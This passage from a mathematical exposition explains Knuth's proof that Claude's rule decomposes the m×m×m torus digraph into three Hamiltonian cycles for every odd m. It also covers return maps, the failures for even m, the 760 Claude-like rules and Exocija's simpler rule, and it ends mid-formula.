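Knuth reports that Stappers then ran Claude's Python program for every odd m from 3 to 101, and that it produced a perfect decomposition each time. The 50 grids have about 13.5 million vertices in total, and the largest has 1,030,301 vertices and 3,090,903 arcs. Some accounts credit this run to the wrong person. For example, the interactive web page *How Generative AI Solved a Combinatorial Open Problem* says Knuth checked the rule by computer for all odd m up to 99.

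If the program is correct, such a run is as good as a proof for the values of m tested, including 101, because the program checks the entire finite grid. But the run does not cover m = 103 or any larger odd number, and Knuth had asked for a construction that works for every m.

The fifty successes were still strong evidence, partly because when a route closes early, the cause is often that m shares a factor with some fixed number in its return map. In the failed example for m = 4, each pass through the layers raises k by 2, so k returns to 0 after two passes. If the fixed number were 13, the rule could pass all of Claude's tests and first fail at m = 13. Stappers's run included every odd prime up to 101, so it would have caught any such number with an odd prime factor in that range. A fixed number with only larger odd prime factors is hard to imagine in a rule that uses only 0 and m−1. But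 routes can close early for other reasons, and the tests could not rule them all out.

In this problem, a pattern that works for small m can fail for larger m. Knuth extended the pattern of each of the 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles for m = 3 to larger odd m. Only 1,012 gave Hamiltonian cycles for m = 5, and 16 of those failed for m = 7. The remaining 996 work for every odd m. Claude's three cycles are patterns of this type, so its tests for m = 3, 5 and 7 were enough to settle the odd case, although nobody could have known that before Knuth's analysis.

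Stappers concluded from his run that the problem was solved for odd m and sent Knuth the news. Knuth thought the conclusion reasonable but still wanted a proof.

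## Knuth's proof for the first cycle

The tests covered the rule only up to m = 101, so Knuth proved for every odd m that each of the three cycles is Hamiltonian, taking them separately and starting with cycle 0. The rule guarantees that the cycles share no arcs, so he only had to show that cycle 0 passes through all m³ vertices before it closes.

The proof is easier to follow if the instructions for cycle 0 are sorted by the value of i:

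| Value of i | Bump in layer 0 | Bump in layers 1 to m−2 | Bump in layer m−1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | k | j | k |
| i from 1 to m−2 | k | j | j |
| i = m−1 | k | k | j |

There is one exception. In layer 0, if j = m−1, the cycle bumps i instead of k.

Knuth puts brackets around any coordinate that is an expression, so 0(m−1)2 is the vertex with i = 0, j = m−1 and k = 2. All coordinates are modulo m. For example, if m = 5 and i = 4, then 2−i is −2, which is 3 modulo 5.

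### One exit for each value of i

The coordinate i changes only when s = 0 and j = m−1. The coordinates of a vertex with s = 0 add up to 0 modulo m, so if j = m−1, then k = 1−i modulo m. Each value of i therefore has exactly one vertex where i changes, the vertex i(m−1)(1−i).

The i-bump leads from there to (i+1)(m−1)(1−i). So the cycle always enters a new value of i at the vertex i(m−1)(2−i), which is in layer 1. For i = 0 this vertex is 0(m−1)2, and for i = m−1 it is (m−1)(m−1)3, because 2−(m−1) equals 3 modulo m.

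A Hamiltonian cycle uses each exit once, so it must visit all m² vertices with a given i consecutively. Having a single exit for each i does not guarantee that cycle 0 does this, because the cycle could reach the exit too early, leaving the missed vertices on other loops. Knuth rules this out by following the route from entry to exit, with separate arguments for i = 0, for i from 1 to m−2, and for i = m−1.

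In each case it is enough to look at layer 0, which contains m vertices with any given i, one for each j. The stretch from entry to exit begins in layer 1 and ends in layer 0, so it passes through all m layers once for every layer-0 vertex it contains. No vertex can occur twice in it, because the bump at a vertex is always the same, so after a repeat the cycle would make the same moves forever and never reach the exit. If the stretch contains all m layer-0 vertices, it therefore consists of m² different vertices with the same i, which is all of them.

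### The vertices with i = 0

The cycle enters at 0(m−1)2, in layer 1, and bumps j in each of the m−2 middle layers. The first of these bumps takes j from m−1 to 0, and the last leads to 0(m−3)2 in layer m−1. There the cycle bumps k and arrives at 0(m−3)3, its first layer-0 vertex with i = 0.

Every layer-0 vertex with i = 0 has the form 0(m−k)k. Unless it is the exit, the next m steps are:

1. In layer 0, bump k. This leads to 0(m−k)(k+1).
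2. In layers 1 to m−2, bump j each time. After m−2 bumps, j has gone up by m−2, which is the same as going down by 2, and the cycle is at 0(m−k−2)(k+1).
3. In layer m−1, bump k. This leads to 0(m−k−2)(k+2), in layer 0.

So k goes up by 2 between one layer-0 vertex and the next, and j goes down by 2. This continues until k = 1, because 0(m−1)1 is the exit.

Starting from 3, k runs through the odd numbers. Since m is odd, k eventually reaches m itself, which counts as 0. It then runs through the even numbers 2, 4, and so on up to m−1, and the next value is m+1, which counts as 1. The layer-0 vertices therefore come in this order:

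0(m−3)3, 0(m−5)5, ..., 02(m−2), 000, 0(m−2)2, 0(m−4)4, ..., 01(m−1), 0(m−1)1

There are (m−1)/2 vertices up to and including 000, another (m−1)/2 from 0(m−2)2 to 01(m−1), and then the exit vertex. That makes m vertices in total, so the cycle visits every vertex with i = 0 before it leaves. For m = 7, the values of k are 3, 5, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 1.

Knuth states the three steps for 1 < k < m. This range leaves out 000, where k = 0, but the same steps apply there. The cycle goes from 000 to 001, bumps j until it reaches 0(m−2)1, and then bumps k to reach 0(m−2)2.

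### The vertices with i from 1 to m−2

The exit from i = 0 leads to 1(m−1)1, which is the entry vertex i(m−1)(2−i) for i = 1. From here until i reaches m−1, the cycle bumps j in every layer except layer 0. The m−1 bumps between the entry vertex and the first layer-0 vertex lower j by 1 modulo m, so that layer-0 vertex is i(m−2)(2−i).

From i(m−2)(2−i), the cycle bumps k once and then bumps j m−1 times. Since coordinates are taken mod m, this raises k by 1 and lowers j by 1, which leads to i(m−3)(3−i). The cycle repeats this until j is m−1. The t-th layer-0 vertex is therefore i(m−1−t)(1−i+t), for 1 ≤ t ≤ m.

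The value of j decreases by 1 at a time from m−2 to 0 and then becomes m−1, so all m values occur, and the exit comes last. The argument is the same for every i in this range and does not use the fact that m is odd.

Knuth's note misprints the last vertex here as i(m−i)(1−i), and he did not correct this in the revision of 16 March. It should be i(m−1)(1−i), as in the list of layer-0 vertices immediately afterwards. The two expressions agree only for i = 1. With m = 5 and i = 2, the misprinted vertex is 234, which is in layer 4 and leads to 244. The correct last vertex is 244, and Knuth's printed cycle for m = 5 goes from there to 344.

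### The vertices with i = m−1

The cycle enters at (m−1)(m−1)3, in layer 1. It now bumps k m−2 times in the middle layers, which lowers k by 2 modulo m and leads to (m−1)(m−1)1 in layer m−1. There it bumps j from m−1 to 0 and arrives at (m−1)01 in layer 0.

From a layer-0 vertex with j below m−1, the cycle bumps k in layer 0 and in all the middle layers, which makes m−1 bumps. It then bumps j once in layer m−1. So this time j goes up by 1 and k goes down by 1:

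(m−1)01, (m−1)10, (m−1)2(m−1), ..., (m−1)(m−1)2

The values of j run from 0 to m−1 in order, so all m layer-0 vertices appear and the exit vertex again comes last. Bumping i at (m−1)(m−1)2 leads to 0(m−1)2, where the cycle entered i = 0. This closes the cycle after m stretches of m² vertices each. Cycle 0 therefore visits all m³ vertices and is Hamiltonian.

The layer-0 vertices for m = 5 show all three patterns. Each row continues from the one above:

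| Value of i | Layer-0 vertices in order | Values of j |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 023, 000, 032, 014, 041 | 2, 0, 3, 1, 4 |
| 1 | 131, 122, 113, 104, 140 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 4 |
| 2 | 230, 221, 212, 203, 244 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 4 |
| 3 | 334, 320, 311, 302, 343 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 4 |
| 4 | 401, 410, 424, 433, 442 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The stretches also show how often the cycle bumps each coordinate, which is m times for i, m(m−1)² times for j and 2m(m−1) times for k. For m = 3 this gives 3, 12 and 12, as in the earlier count, and for m = 5 it gives 5, 80 and 40.

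### The return map

The argument is shorter with a formula for the return map, which takes each layer-0 vertex to the next layer-0 vertex on the cycle. The pair (i, j) stands for the layer-0 vertex with k = −i−j modulo m.

The first of the m steps starts in layer 0. It raises i by 1 if j = m−1, and otherwise it bumps k and leaves both i and j alone. After that i stays fixed, and j changes only when the cycle bumps it in one of the layers from 1 to m−1. The table of instructions gives the number of these j-bumps:

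- If the new i is 0, the cycle bumps j in the m−2 middle layers, so j changes by m−2, or −2 modulo m.
- If the new i is between 1 and m−2, it bumps j in the middle layers and in layer m−1. That makes m−1 bumps, or −1 modulo m.
- If the new i is m−1, it bumps j only in layer m−1, so j changes by +1.

The return map therefore raises i by 1 if j = m−1, and then adds −2, −1 or +1 to j, depending on the new i. In *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*, Reitbauer uses the same kind of count to obtain the return maps for his simpler rule.

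Let d be the amount added to j for a particular value of i. The cycle comes to this value from a vertex with j = m−1, so after t returns j is m−1+td mod m. This equals m−1 again when td is a multiple of m. If d and m have no common factor, this first happens at t = m. The m values of j up to that point are all different, because if two were equal, td would be a multiple of m for some smaller positive t. So j takes every value once before i changes.

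Because m is odd, 1 and 2 are both coprime to m, so this holds for every i. After m returns at each of the m values of i, the map has gone through all m² pairs and is back at its starting pair.

A single loop through the m² vertices of layer 0 gives a cycle of length m³, as the return-map lemma states. *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026), a paper by OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Pro about a different rule, proves the lemma under a weaker assumption, without a separate check that the cycle enters every vertex only once. A vertex of layer 0 can recur only after a multiple of m steps, so if the return map needs m² applications to bring it back, the cycle needs m·m² = m³ steps. The cycle therefore passes through m³ different vertices, which is every vertex in the grid.

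The return map is also an odometer once its vertices are relabeled with the pairs (u, v) from Park's standard example. Here v is i, and u is the vertex's position among the layer-0 vertices with that i, counted from 1, except that the exit has u = 0. In the row for i = 0 in the m = 5 table, for example, 023 has u = 1, 000 has u = 2, and the exit 041 has u = 0. Each return raises u by 1, and raises v only from an exit, where u is 0.

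The position u is (j+1)/d modulo m. Dividing by −2 modulo m is possible only when m is odd. Park uses the same division for one cycle of his own construction for odd m, where k changes by −2 at every return.

### The order for m = 3

With m = 3, the formula is short enough to check in full. Starting from 000, each row applies the return map once:

| Vertex | (i, j) | New i | Added to j | Next (i, j) | Next vertex |
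|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | (0, 0) | 0 | −2 | (0, 1) | 012 |
| 012 | (0, 1) | 0 | −2 | (0, 2) | 021 |
| 021 | (0, 2) | 1 | −1 | (1, 1) | 111 |
| 111 | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | (1, 0) | 102 |
| 102 | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | (1, 2) | 120 |
| 120 | (1, 2) | 2 | +1 | (2, 0) | 201 |
| 201 | (2, 0) | 2 | +1 | (2, 1) | 210 |
| 210 | (2, 1) | 2 | +1 | (2, 2) | 222 |
| 222 | (2, 2) | 0 | −2 | (0, 0) | 000 |

Cycle 0 visits the layer-0 vertices in the order 000, 012, 021, 111, 102, 120, 201, 210, 222 and back to 000. These are every third vertex of its complete route given earlier, starting from 000. In the third row, i changes from 0 to 1 before j changes, so the amount added to j is −1, not −2. Using the old i would give (1, 0), or vertex 102, and the cycle would seem to skip 111.

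### Where the proof uses odd m

The proof for cycle 0 uses the fact that m is odd only for the step of −2 at i = 0. The steps of −1 and +1 reach every value of j for any m. If m were even, the cycle would leave i = 0 after visiting only half of the layer-0 vertices there.

The proof does not require m to be prime. For m = 9, the values of k at i = 0 are 3, 5, 7, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 1, which include all nine possible values. A step of −3 would fail here because it reaches only three of them. The formula also settles cycle 0 for values of m above 101, which the test runs had left in doubt, because it adds only −2, −1 or +1 to j.

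The step is −2 because the rule has a special string, "210", in layer m−1 when i = 0. This string makes cycle 0 bump k where it would otherwise bump j. If the rule used "120" throughout layer m−1, the step at i = 0 would be −1, and cycle 0 would be Hamiltonian for every m. But the special string provides the only condition in cycle 1's instructions. Without it, the coordinate that cycle 1 bumps would depend only on the layer, and cycle 1 would close after at most m² steps.

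## The second and third cycles, and where odd m is needed

Knuth covers cycles 1 and 2 in a short appendix. He lists the order in which each cycle visits the layer-0 vertices, but leaves readers to check that order against the rule. The return maps make this check quick. As before, (i, j) stands for a layer-0 vertex, and it is enough to show that each return map is a single loop.

### Cycle 1

Starting from (i, j), one return of cycle 1 goes like this:

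1. In layer 0, j goes up by 1.
2. In the m−2 middle layers, i goes up by m−2, which is the same as going down by 2.
3. In layer m−1, the first coordinate is now i−2. If this is 0, the cycle bumps j again. Otherwise it bumps k, which changes neither i nor j.

j increases a second time only if i was 2 at the start. The return map therefore sends (i, j) to (i−2, j+1), except that it sends (2, j) to (0, j+2).

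Each return lowers i by 2, whatever j is. Since m is odd, i takes all m values before repeating. Starting from 0, it runs through the odd numbers m−2, m−4, ..., 1 and then the even numbers m−1, m−3, ..., 2. Over these m returns, j goes up by 1 m−1 times and by 2 once. The total increase is m+1, which is 1 modulo m, so m returns take (i, j) to (i, j+1).

As in the odometer, all m² pairs therefore appear before any of them repeats, and cycle 1 is Hamiltonian.

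For m = 5, each row below is one round of five returns, and each row continues from the one above:

| Round | i = 0 | i = 3 | i = 1 | i = 4 | i = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 311 | 122 | 433 | 244 |
| 1 | 014 | 320 | 131 | 442 | 203 |
| 2 | 023 | 334 | 140 | 401 | 212 |
| 3 | 032 | 343 | 104 | 410 | 221 |
| 4 | 041 | 302 | 113 | 424 | 230 |

Within a row, j goes up by 1 at each step. From the end of one row to the start of the next, it goes up by 2. For example, j goes from 4 to 1 between 244 and 014. Down each column j goes up by 1, so every column contains all five vertices that have that column's value of i.

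Knuth gives the same order in general form. His round k begins at 0k(−k), continues with (−2)(1+k)(1−k) and (−4)(2+k)(2−k), and ends at 2(−1+k)(−1−k). Here k is the round number, not the third coordinate. With m = 5 and k = 1, his formula gives 014, 320, 131, 442 and 203, as in the table.

### Clocks and carries

The argument for cycle 1 is a case of the criterion from Park's March paper mentioned earlier, for maps on pairs (x, y) of the form

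(x, y) → (x + d, y + α(x)).

Park calls x the clock and α(x) the carry.

Suppose d and m have no common factor. The clock then takes all m values in m steps, so m steps take any pair (x, y) to (x, y + Δ), where Δ = α(0) + α(1) + ... + α(m−1) is the total carry. If g is the greatest common divisor of Δ and m, y first returns to its starting value after m/g rounds of m steps. Every loop therefore has m²/g pairs, and there are g loops. The map is a single loop exactly when Δ and m have no common factor.

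For example, if m = 9 and the total carry is 3, the map on layer 0 splits into three loops of 27 vertices, so the full route in the grid forms three loops of length 243 instead of one of length 729.

In cycle 1 the clock is i, with step −2. The carry is 2 when i = 2 and 1 for every other i, so the total is m+1, or 1 modulo m. Because only the total matters, the extra 1 could occur at any other single value of i and cycle 1 would still be Hamiltonian for every odd m, although the other two cycles might not be. If it occurred at three values of i, the total would be 3 modulo m, and cycle 1 would not be Hamiltonian when m is a multiple of 3.

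Cycle 1 of Reitbauer's simpler rule, from *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*, has a different total carry. It uses j as the clock, again with step −2. It bumps i once when j = m−1 and once when j = 2, so the total is 2. When m = 3, these are the same value of j and the cycle bumps i twice there, so the total is still 2. Reitbauer's proof needs odd m for both the clock and the carry, whereas Claude's cycle 1 needs it only for the clock.

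Park (2026) later extended the criterion in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 7-torus at odd modulus* by letting the clock be any map that runs through a finite set in a single loop, instead of a number that grows by a fixed step. The same test then works one coordinate at a time in higher dimensions, because a loop through several coordinates can serve as the clock for the next one. *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* (Park, 2026) also covers clocks that split into several loops. Each loop of the clock then has its own total carry, and the greatest common divisor of that total and m gives the number of loops above it. This version shows what happens to cycle 1 when m is even.

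### Cycle 2

From a layer-0 vertex (i, j) with j below m−1, cycle 2 first bumps i. If i+1 is not m−1, the cycle bumps k in all m−2 middle layers and then bumps i again, so (i, j) goes to (i+2, j). If i+1 is m−1, the cycle instead bumps j in all the middle layers, which lowers j by 2 modulo m, and then bumps i from m−1 to 0. So (m−2, j) goes to (0, j−2).

If j = m−1, the first bump is a k-bump, so i doesn't change. If i ≠ m−1, the middle layers again contribute only k-bumps, and the last bump takes (i, m−1) to (i+1, m−1). If i = m−1, the middle layers lower j by 2, and the cycle goes from (m−1, m−1) to (0, m−3).

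The full return map is:

| Value of j | Usual move | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| j is not m−1 | (i, j) to (i+2, j) | (m−2, j) to (0, j−2) |
| j = m−1 | (i, j) to (i+1, j) | (m−1, j) to (0, j−2) |

The m layer-0 vertices with the same j form a row, which the cycle always enters at i = 0. In a row with j below m−1, i takes the values 0, 2, 4, ..., m−1 and then 1, 3, ..., m−2. Because m is odd, the even values end at m−1, and the next step leads to 1. The cycle therefore visits every vertex in the row before leaving from i = m−2. In the row with j = m−1, i runs from 0 to m−1 in order, so the cycle again visits every vertex before leaving.

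The cycle therefore completes each row before moving to another. It always moves from row j to row j−2, and since m is odd, it passes through all m rows before returning to the first. It visits all m² layer-0 vertices before closing, so cycle 2 is Hamiltonian.

The order for m = 5 shows both kinds of row:

| Value of j | Layer-0 vertices in order | Values of i |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 203, 401, 104, 302 | 0, 2, 4, 1, 3 |
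| 3 | 032, 230, 433, 131, 334 | 0, 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| 1 | 014, 212, 410, 113, 311 | 0, 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| 4 | 041, 140, 244, 343, 442 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 023, 221, 424, 122, 320 | 0, 2, 4, 1, 3 |

The rows resemble the blocks with constant i in the proof for cycle 0. But cycle 0 visits all m² vertices with a given i consecutively, across all layers, while in cycle 2 only the layer-0 vertices of a row come one after another. When cycle 2 leaves row j, it bumps j repeatedly in the middle layers. For m = 5, it goes from 302 in row 0 through 402, 412, 422 and 432 to 032 in row 3, so it passes vertices with j = 1 and j = 2 long before it reaches those rows in layer 0.

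In cycle 2, the size of the step in i depends on j, and j changes only at certain values of i, so the cycle does not have the form of a clock and a carry as it stands. A lemma in Park's March paper handles maps of this kind by taking returns a second time. From each vertex in a chosen subset, we follow the map until it first reaches a chosen vertex again, and count the steps. If these first returns form a single loop through the chosen vertices, and the step counts add up to the size of the whole set, the map is a single loop. For cycle 2, the chosen vertices are the m layer-0 vertices with i = 0. Each first return lowers j by 2 and takes m applications of the return map, so the step counts add up to m², as required.

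GPT-5.4 Pro used a similar "excursion lemma" in *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles*. The lemma requires the stretches between first returns to be disjoint and to cover every vertex, instead of adding up the step counts. In Claude's cycle 2, an especially simple case, each stretch is one row.

Relabelling can also turn cycle 2 into a clock and a carry. Let p be the position of a vertex in its row, counted from 0. Then p is i/2 modulo m if j is not m−1, and p is i if j is m−1. Each return raises p by 1, and j drops by 2 only when p is m−1. The clock has step 1 and the total carry is −2, so Park's criterion gives a single loop for odd m.

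### The complete routes for m = 3

With m = 3, both routes are short enough to list in full. Each row of the table shows one return, and its layer-2 vertex leads to the layer-0 vertex in the next row. The last row leads back to 000.

| Cycle 1: layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Cycle 2: layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 010 | 110 | 000 | 100 | 101 |
| 111 | 121 | 221 | 201 | 001 | 002 |
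| 222 | 202 | 002 | 102 | 202 | 212 |
| 012 | 022 | 122 | 012 | 112 | 110 |
| 120 | 100 | 200 | 210 | 010 | 011 |
| 201 | 211 | 011 | 111 | 211 | 221 |
| 021 | 001 | 101 | 021 | 022 | 020 |
| 102 | 112 | 212 | 120 | 121 | 122 |
| 210 | 220 | 020 | 222 | 220 | 200 |

Cycle 1 visits layer 0 in the order 000, 111, 222, 012, 120, 201, 021, 102, 210. Cycle 2 visits it in the order 000, 201, 102, 012, 210, 111, 021, 120, 222. Each column of the table contains all nine vertices of its layer.

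In cycle 1, i seems to go up by 1 at each return because −2 and +1 are the same modulo 3. For the same reason, the three vertices with j = 0 come first in cycle 2, then those with j = 1, and then those with j = 2. Within a row, the order of i is 0, 2, 1 for j = 0 and j = 1, but 0, 1, 2 for j = 2.

### What goes wrong when m is even

Cycle 1 needs m to be odd only for its clock. If m is even, a step of −2 never takes i from an even value to an odd one, so the cycle cannot reach every vertex. When m is odd, the carry adds no further condition because its total is 1.

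Cycle 2 requires m to be odd for two reasons. If m were even, the step of +2 in every row except j = m−1 would reach only the even values of i before the cycle left the row. The step of −2 from row to row would also reach only half of the rows. Either problem alone would prevent the cycle from being Hamiltonian.

These 2s all come from the two special layers, 0 and m−1. A cycle that bumps the same coordinate in all m−2 of the middle layers changes that coordinate by −2 mod m. This explains the clock of cycle 1, the change of row in cycle 2 and the step at i = 0 in cycle 0. The step of +2 within a row of cycle 2 comes from bumping i once in each special layer.

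For m = 4, the smallest even value for which a decomposition exists, all three cycles break:

| Cycle | Step that needs odd m | Loops for m = 4 | Their lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 in j, when i = 0 | 2 | 56, 8 |
| 1 | −2 in i, at every return | 3 | 32, 16, 16 |
| 2 | +2 in i within most rows, and −2 in j between rows | 5 | 24, 16, 8, 8, 8 |

Park's count for a split clock explains the three loops of cycle 1. Among the even values of i, two returns raise j by 1 + 2 = 3, which shares no factor greater than 1 with 4, so there is one loop. Among the odd values, two returns raise j by 2. The greatest common divisor of 2 and 4 is 2, so there are two loops.

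For cycle 2, the counting lemma shows how many vertices the route from one row to the next misses. When m = 4, the first return takes two steps in rows j = 0, 1 and 2 and four steps in row j = 3, for a total of 10 instead of 16. The six missing vertices are those with odd i in rows j = 0, 1 and 2, and they lie on the three loops of length 8.

When m is even and at least 4, all three cycles split into separate loops, and in two of them the number of loops grows with m. Cycle 0 always splits into two loops. Cycle 1 splits into m/2 + 1 loops if m is a multiple of 4, and m/2 + 2 if not. Cycle 2 splits into m + 1. For m = 100, the three cycles have 2, 51 and 101 loops. Reitbauer and Park's rules for odd m work somewhat better when m is even, since only one of their three cycles fails.

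None of these failures can occur for odd m, because the clock steps and total carries in the proofs are all ±1 or ±2, which share no factor greater than 1 with an odd number. All three of Claude's cycles are therefore Hamiltonian for every odd m ≥ 3. Since the rule also gives each arc to exactly one cycle, the three cycles decompose the grid.

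## The 760 rules of the same kind

Claude's rule is one of hundreds that work for every odd m. After proving it correct, Knuth considered all rules that single out the same few values, and showed that how they behave on the 3×3×3 grid largely determines which of them work.

### Claude-like rules

Claude's program compares i, j and s only with 0 and m−1. Knuth calls a rule "Claude-like" if the direction string at a vertex depends only on whether i, j and s are each 0, m−1 or neither. Such a rule can't treat j = 1 or layer 2 of a large grid as special, and k affects it only through s.

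The variables i, j and s each have three possibilities, which makes 27 combinations. A Claude-like rule is therefore a list of 27 strings, whatever the size of the grid. Claude's list has so many repeats that it fits into a table of six lines.

When m = 3, "neither" can only mean 1, so each combination describes exactly one vertex. Each assignment of strings to the 27 vertices of this grid therefore defines a different Claude-like rule for all larger grids, and there are no others. There are 6²⁷ such rules, and most already fail at m = 3.

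### Stretching a small cycle

The same idea works for a single cycle. Knuth gives a recipe that takes a Hamiltonian cycle for m = 3 and produces a pattern of moves for any odd m. To find the move at a vertex IJK of the large grid:

1. Work out the layer S, which is I + J + K modulo m.
2. Shrink I, J and S to i, j and s. A 0 stays 0, m−1 becomes 2, and everything in between becomes 1.
3. Set k to s − i − j modulo 3.
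4. See which coordinate the small cycle bumps at ijk, and bump the same coordinate at IJK.

Knuth's example is vertex 301 for m = 5. Here I = 3 shrinks to 1, J = 0 stays 0, and S = 4 shrinks to 2, so k = 2 − 1 − 0 = 1. The cycle therefore bumps the same coordinate at 301 as it does at 101 in the small grid. Claude's cycle 0 for m = 3 bumps j at 101, going to 111, so the m = 5 version goes from 301 to 311.

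The third step computes k from s because shrinking K directly could give the wrong layer. For example, when m = 5, vertex 023 is in layer 0. Shrinking all three coordinates would give 011, which is in layer 2 of the small grid. The recipe gives 012, which is in layer 0.

Some small vertices control many more vertices of the large grid than others. The eight where i, j and s are all 0 or 2 control one each. Vertex 112, where i, j and s are all 1, controls (m−2)³, which is 94% of the grid for m = 101.

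Knuth calls a Hamiltonian cycle for m = 3 "generalizable" if this recipe turns it into a Hamiltonian cycle for every odd m. Claude's cycle 0 is generalizable because the recipe reproduces Claude's instructions for every m and the earlier proof covers every odd m. The same is true of cycles 1 and 2.

### A cycle that does not stretch

Most Hamiltonian cycles for m = 3 are not generalizable. Knuth's counterexample is the first in numerical order, which starts 000, 001, 002, 012, 010, 011. For m = 5, the stretched route starts 000, 001, 002, 003, 004, 014 and returns to 000 after 75 steps instead of 125. It visits all 25 vertices with i = 0 and all 25 with i = 4, but only 10 with i = 1, 5 with i = 2 and 10 with i = 3.

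The stretched pattern never enters 122, one of the missing vertices, wherever it starts. The three arcs into 122 come from 022, 112 and 121. The recipe shrinks 022 to 011, where the small cycle bumps j, so the route goes from 022 to 032. It shrinks 112 and 121 to 110, where the small cycle bumps i, so the route goes from 112 to 212 and from 121 to 221.

The middle values cause the trouble. Vertex 122 shrinks to 111, which the small cycle enters by a j-bump from 101, where j = 0. In the large grid, the j-bump into 122 would have to come from 112, where j = 1. The small grid has only one middle value, so we can't learn from it how the pattern behaves between two neighbouring middle values.

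### Knuth's theorem

Knuth proved that a Claude-like rule gives a valid decomposition for every odd m > 1 if and only if each of its three cycles for m = 3 is generalizable.

The proof relies on the rule and the recipe producing the same moves. For any odd m, the moves of cycle c in the large grid are the stretched moves of cycle c in the small one, because both come from the same list of 27 strings.

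Suppose first that the rule works for every odd m. Then its three cycles are Hamiltonian for m = 3, and their stretched versions are Hamiltonian for every larger odd m, which is the definition of generalizable.

If all three cycles are generalizable, then for any odd m, each stretched cycle visits every vertex once. Because every string is a permutation, the three cycles together use each arc exactly once, as in Claude's rule, so they form a decomposition.

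The argument takes only a few lines because the definition of "generalizable" assumes that a small cycle extends to every odd m. Proving this for a given cycle is the hard part, and someone still has to do it, as Knuth did for Claude's. But the theorem lets each cycle be checked separately, and the 3×3×3 grid has a limited number of them.

### The counts

Knuth gives these totals:

| Objects for m = 3 | Number |
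|---|---|
| Hamiltonian cycles | 11,502 |
| Those that stretch to a Hamiltonian cycle for m = 5 | 1,012 |
| Those that do so for both m = 5 and m = 7 | 996 |
| Decompositions into three Hamiltonian cycles | 4,554 |
| Decompositions that use only the 996 cycles | 760 |

To count the decompositions, Knuth set up an exact cover problem. Such a problem has a set of items and a list of options, each containing some of the items, and the task is to choose options that together contain every item exactly once. Here the items are the 81 arcs and the options are the 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles, each containing 27 arcs, so a solution is three cycles that share no arc. Of the about 254 billion ways to choose three cycles, 4,554 are solutions. The order of the three cycles doesn't count.

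Restricting the options to the 996 cycles leaves 760 solutions, about a sixth of the total. By the theorem, these correspond to the Claude-like decompositions that are valid for every odd m.

One in six is surprisingly high, since only about one Hamiltonian cycle in twelve is among the 996. If the three cycles of a decomposition stretched independently, only about 3 of the 4,554 decompositions would pass, but the cycles constrain each other. In layers with the pattern from exploration 30, where one cycle always bumps the same coordinate, all three cycles still enter every vertex once after stretching, which probably explains much of the excess.

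A cycle can also be generalizable without belonging to any decomposition. Claude's three-dimensional serpentine from exploration 4 is an example, since its moves depend only on s and i in the Claude-like way.

### The missing proof for the 996

Knuth asserts that the 996 cycles extend to every odd m, but his note contains no proof, and nobody seems to have published one since. He introduces the family as cycles "for which such proofs exist", so he may have had in mind arguments like the one for Claude's cycle 0.

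The computer checks for m = 3, 5 and 7 cannot replace a proof, because a cycle could pass all three and fail at a larger m. Claude's own tests had left the same doubt.

Because of this gap, the true count could be lower than 760 but not higher. A Claude-like rule that works for every odd m must work for 3, 5 and 7, so its cycles are among the 996 and the rule is among the 760. The count would be lower if a cycle used in one of the 760 decompositions failed for some larger odd m. Claude's rule would still hold, because the proofs of its three cycles do not use the count.

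### Exocija's rule

Number 369 on Knuth's list is simpler than Claude's rule. A correspondent using the name "Exocija" found it independently of the list and proved it in *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*. Cycle 1 in that note was the earlier example of a total carry of 2. Exocija told Knuth that the proof came from pasting text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

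The rule tests only s and j:

| Layer | Condition | String | Cycle 0 bumps | Cycle 1 bumps | Cycle 2 bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m−1 | "201" | k | i | j |
| s = 0 | any other j | "021" | i | k | j |
| 0 < s < m−1 | none | "012" | i | j | k |
| s = m−1 | j = 0 | "102" | j | i | k |
| s = m−1 | any other j | "120" | j | k | i |

In all layers but two, every vertex has "012", so each cycle keeps bumping its own coordinate. For m = 101, these layers contain 98% of the vertices. Every rule needs at least two exceptional layers, because the argument against repairing Claude's near miss from exploration 27 applies to any single layer.

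Knuth considers this rule "probably the simplest possible, from the standpoint of computation", though he adds that its proof might not be the simplest.

### Its three return maps

The clock-and-carry criterion makes the proof short. Under this criterion, a return map is a single loop if neither the clock's step nor the total carry shares a factor with m. As before, (i, j) is a vertex of layer 0. For all three cycles, j is the clock and i collects the carries.

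**Cycle 0.** In layer 0 the cycle bumps i, unless j = m−1, when it bumps k. It then bumps i in the m−2 middle layers and j in layer m−1. So i goes up by m−1, which is the same as going down by 1, or it goes down by 2 if j was m−1. The return map is

(i, j) → (i−1, j+1), except that (i, m−1) → (i−2, 0).

The clock has step 1. Over m returns, i decreases by 2 once and by 1 the other m−1 times, so the total carry is −(m+1), which is −1 modulo m. The step and the total carry are both coprime to every m, so cycle 0 is Hamiltonian for both odd and even m.

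**Cycle 2.** This cycle first bumps j, then bumps k throughout the middle layers. In layer m−1 it bumps i, unless j is now 0, when it bumps k. The value of j there is 0 only if it was m−1 at the start. The return map is

(i, j) → (i+1, j+1), except that (i, m−1) → (i, 0).

The clock again has step 1, and the total carry is m−1, which is −1 modulo m. Cycle 2 is therefore also Hamiltonian for every m.

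*An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph* reaches the same result by changing coordinates. With x = i + j for cycle 0 and x = i − j for cycle 2, both return maps become the same counter. The counter raises j by 1 each time and lowers x by 1 whenever j wraps round to 0.

**Cycle 1.** In layer 0 the cycle bumps i if j = m−1, and otherwise k. The middle layers add m−2 bumps of j, so j goes down by 2. In layer m−1 the cycle bumps i if j has become 0, which happens when it started at 2, and otherwise it bumps k. The return map is

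(i, j) → (i + ε(j), j−2),

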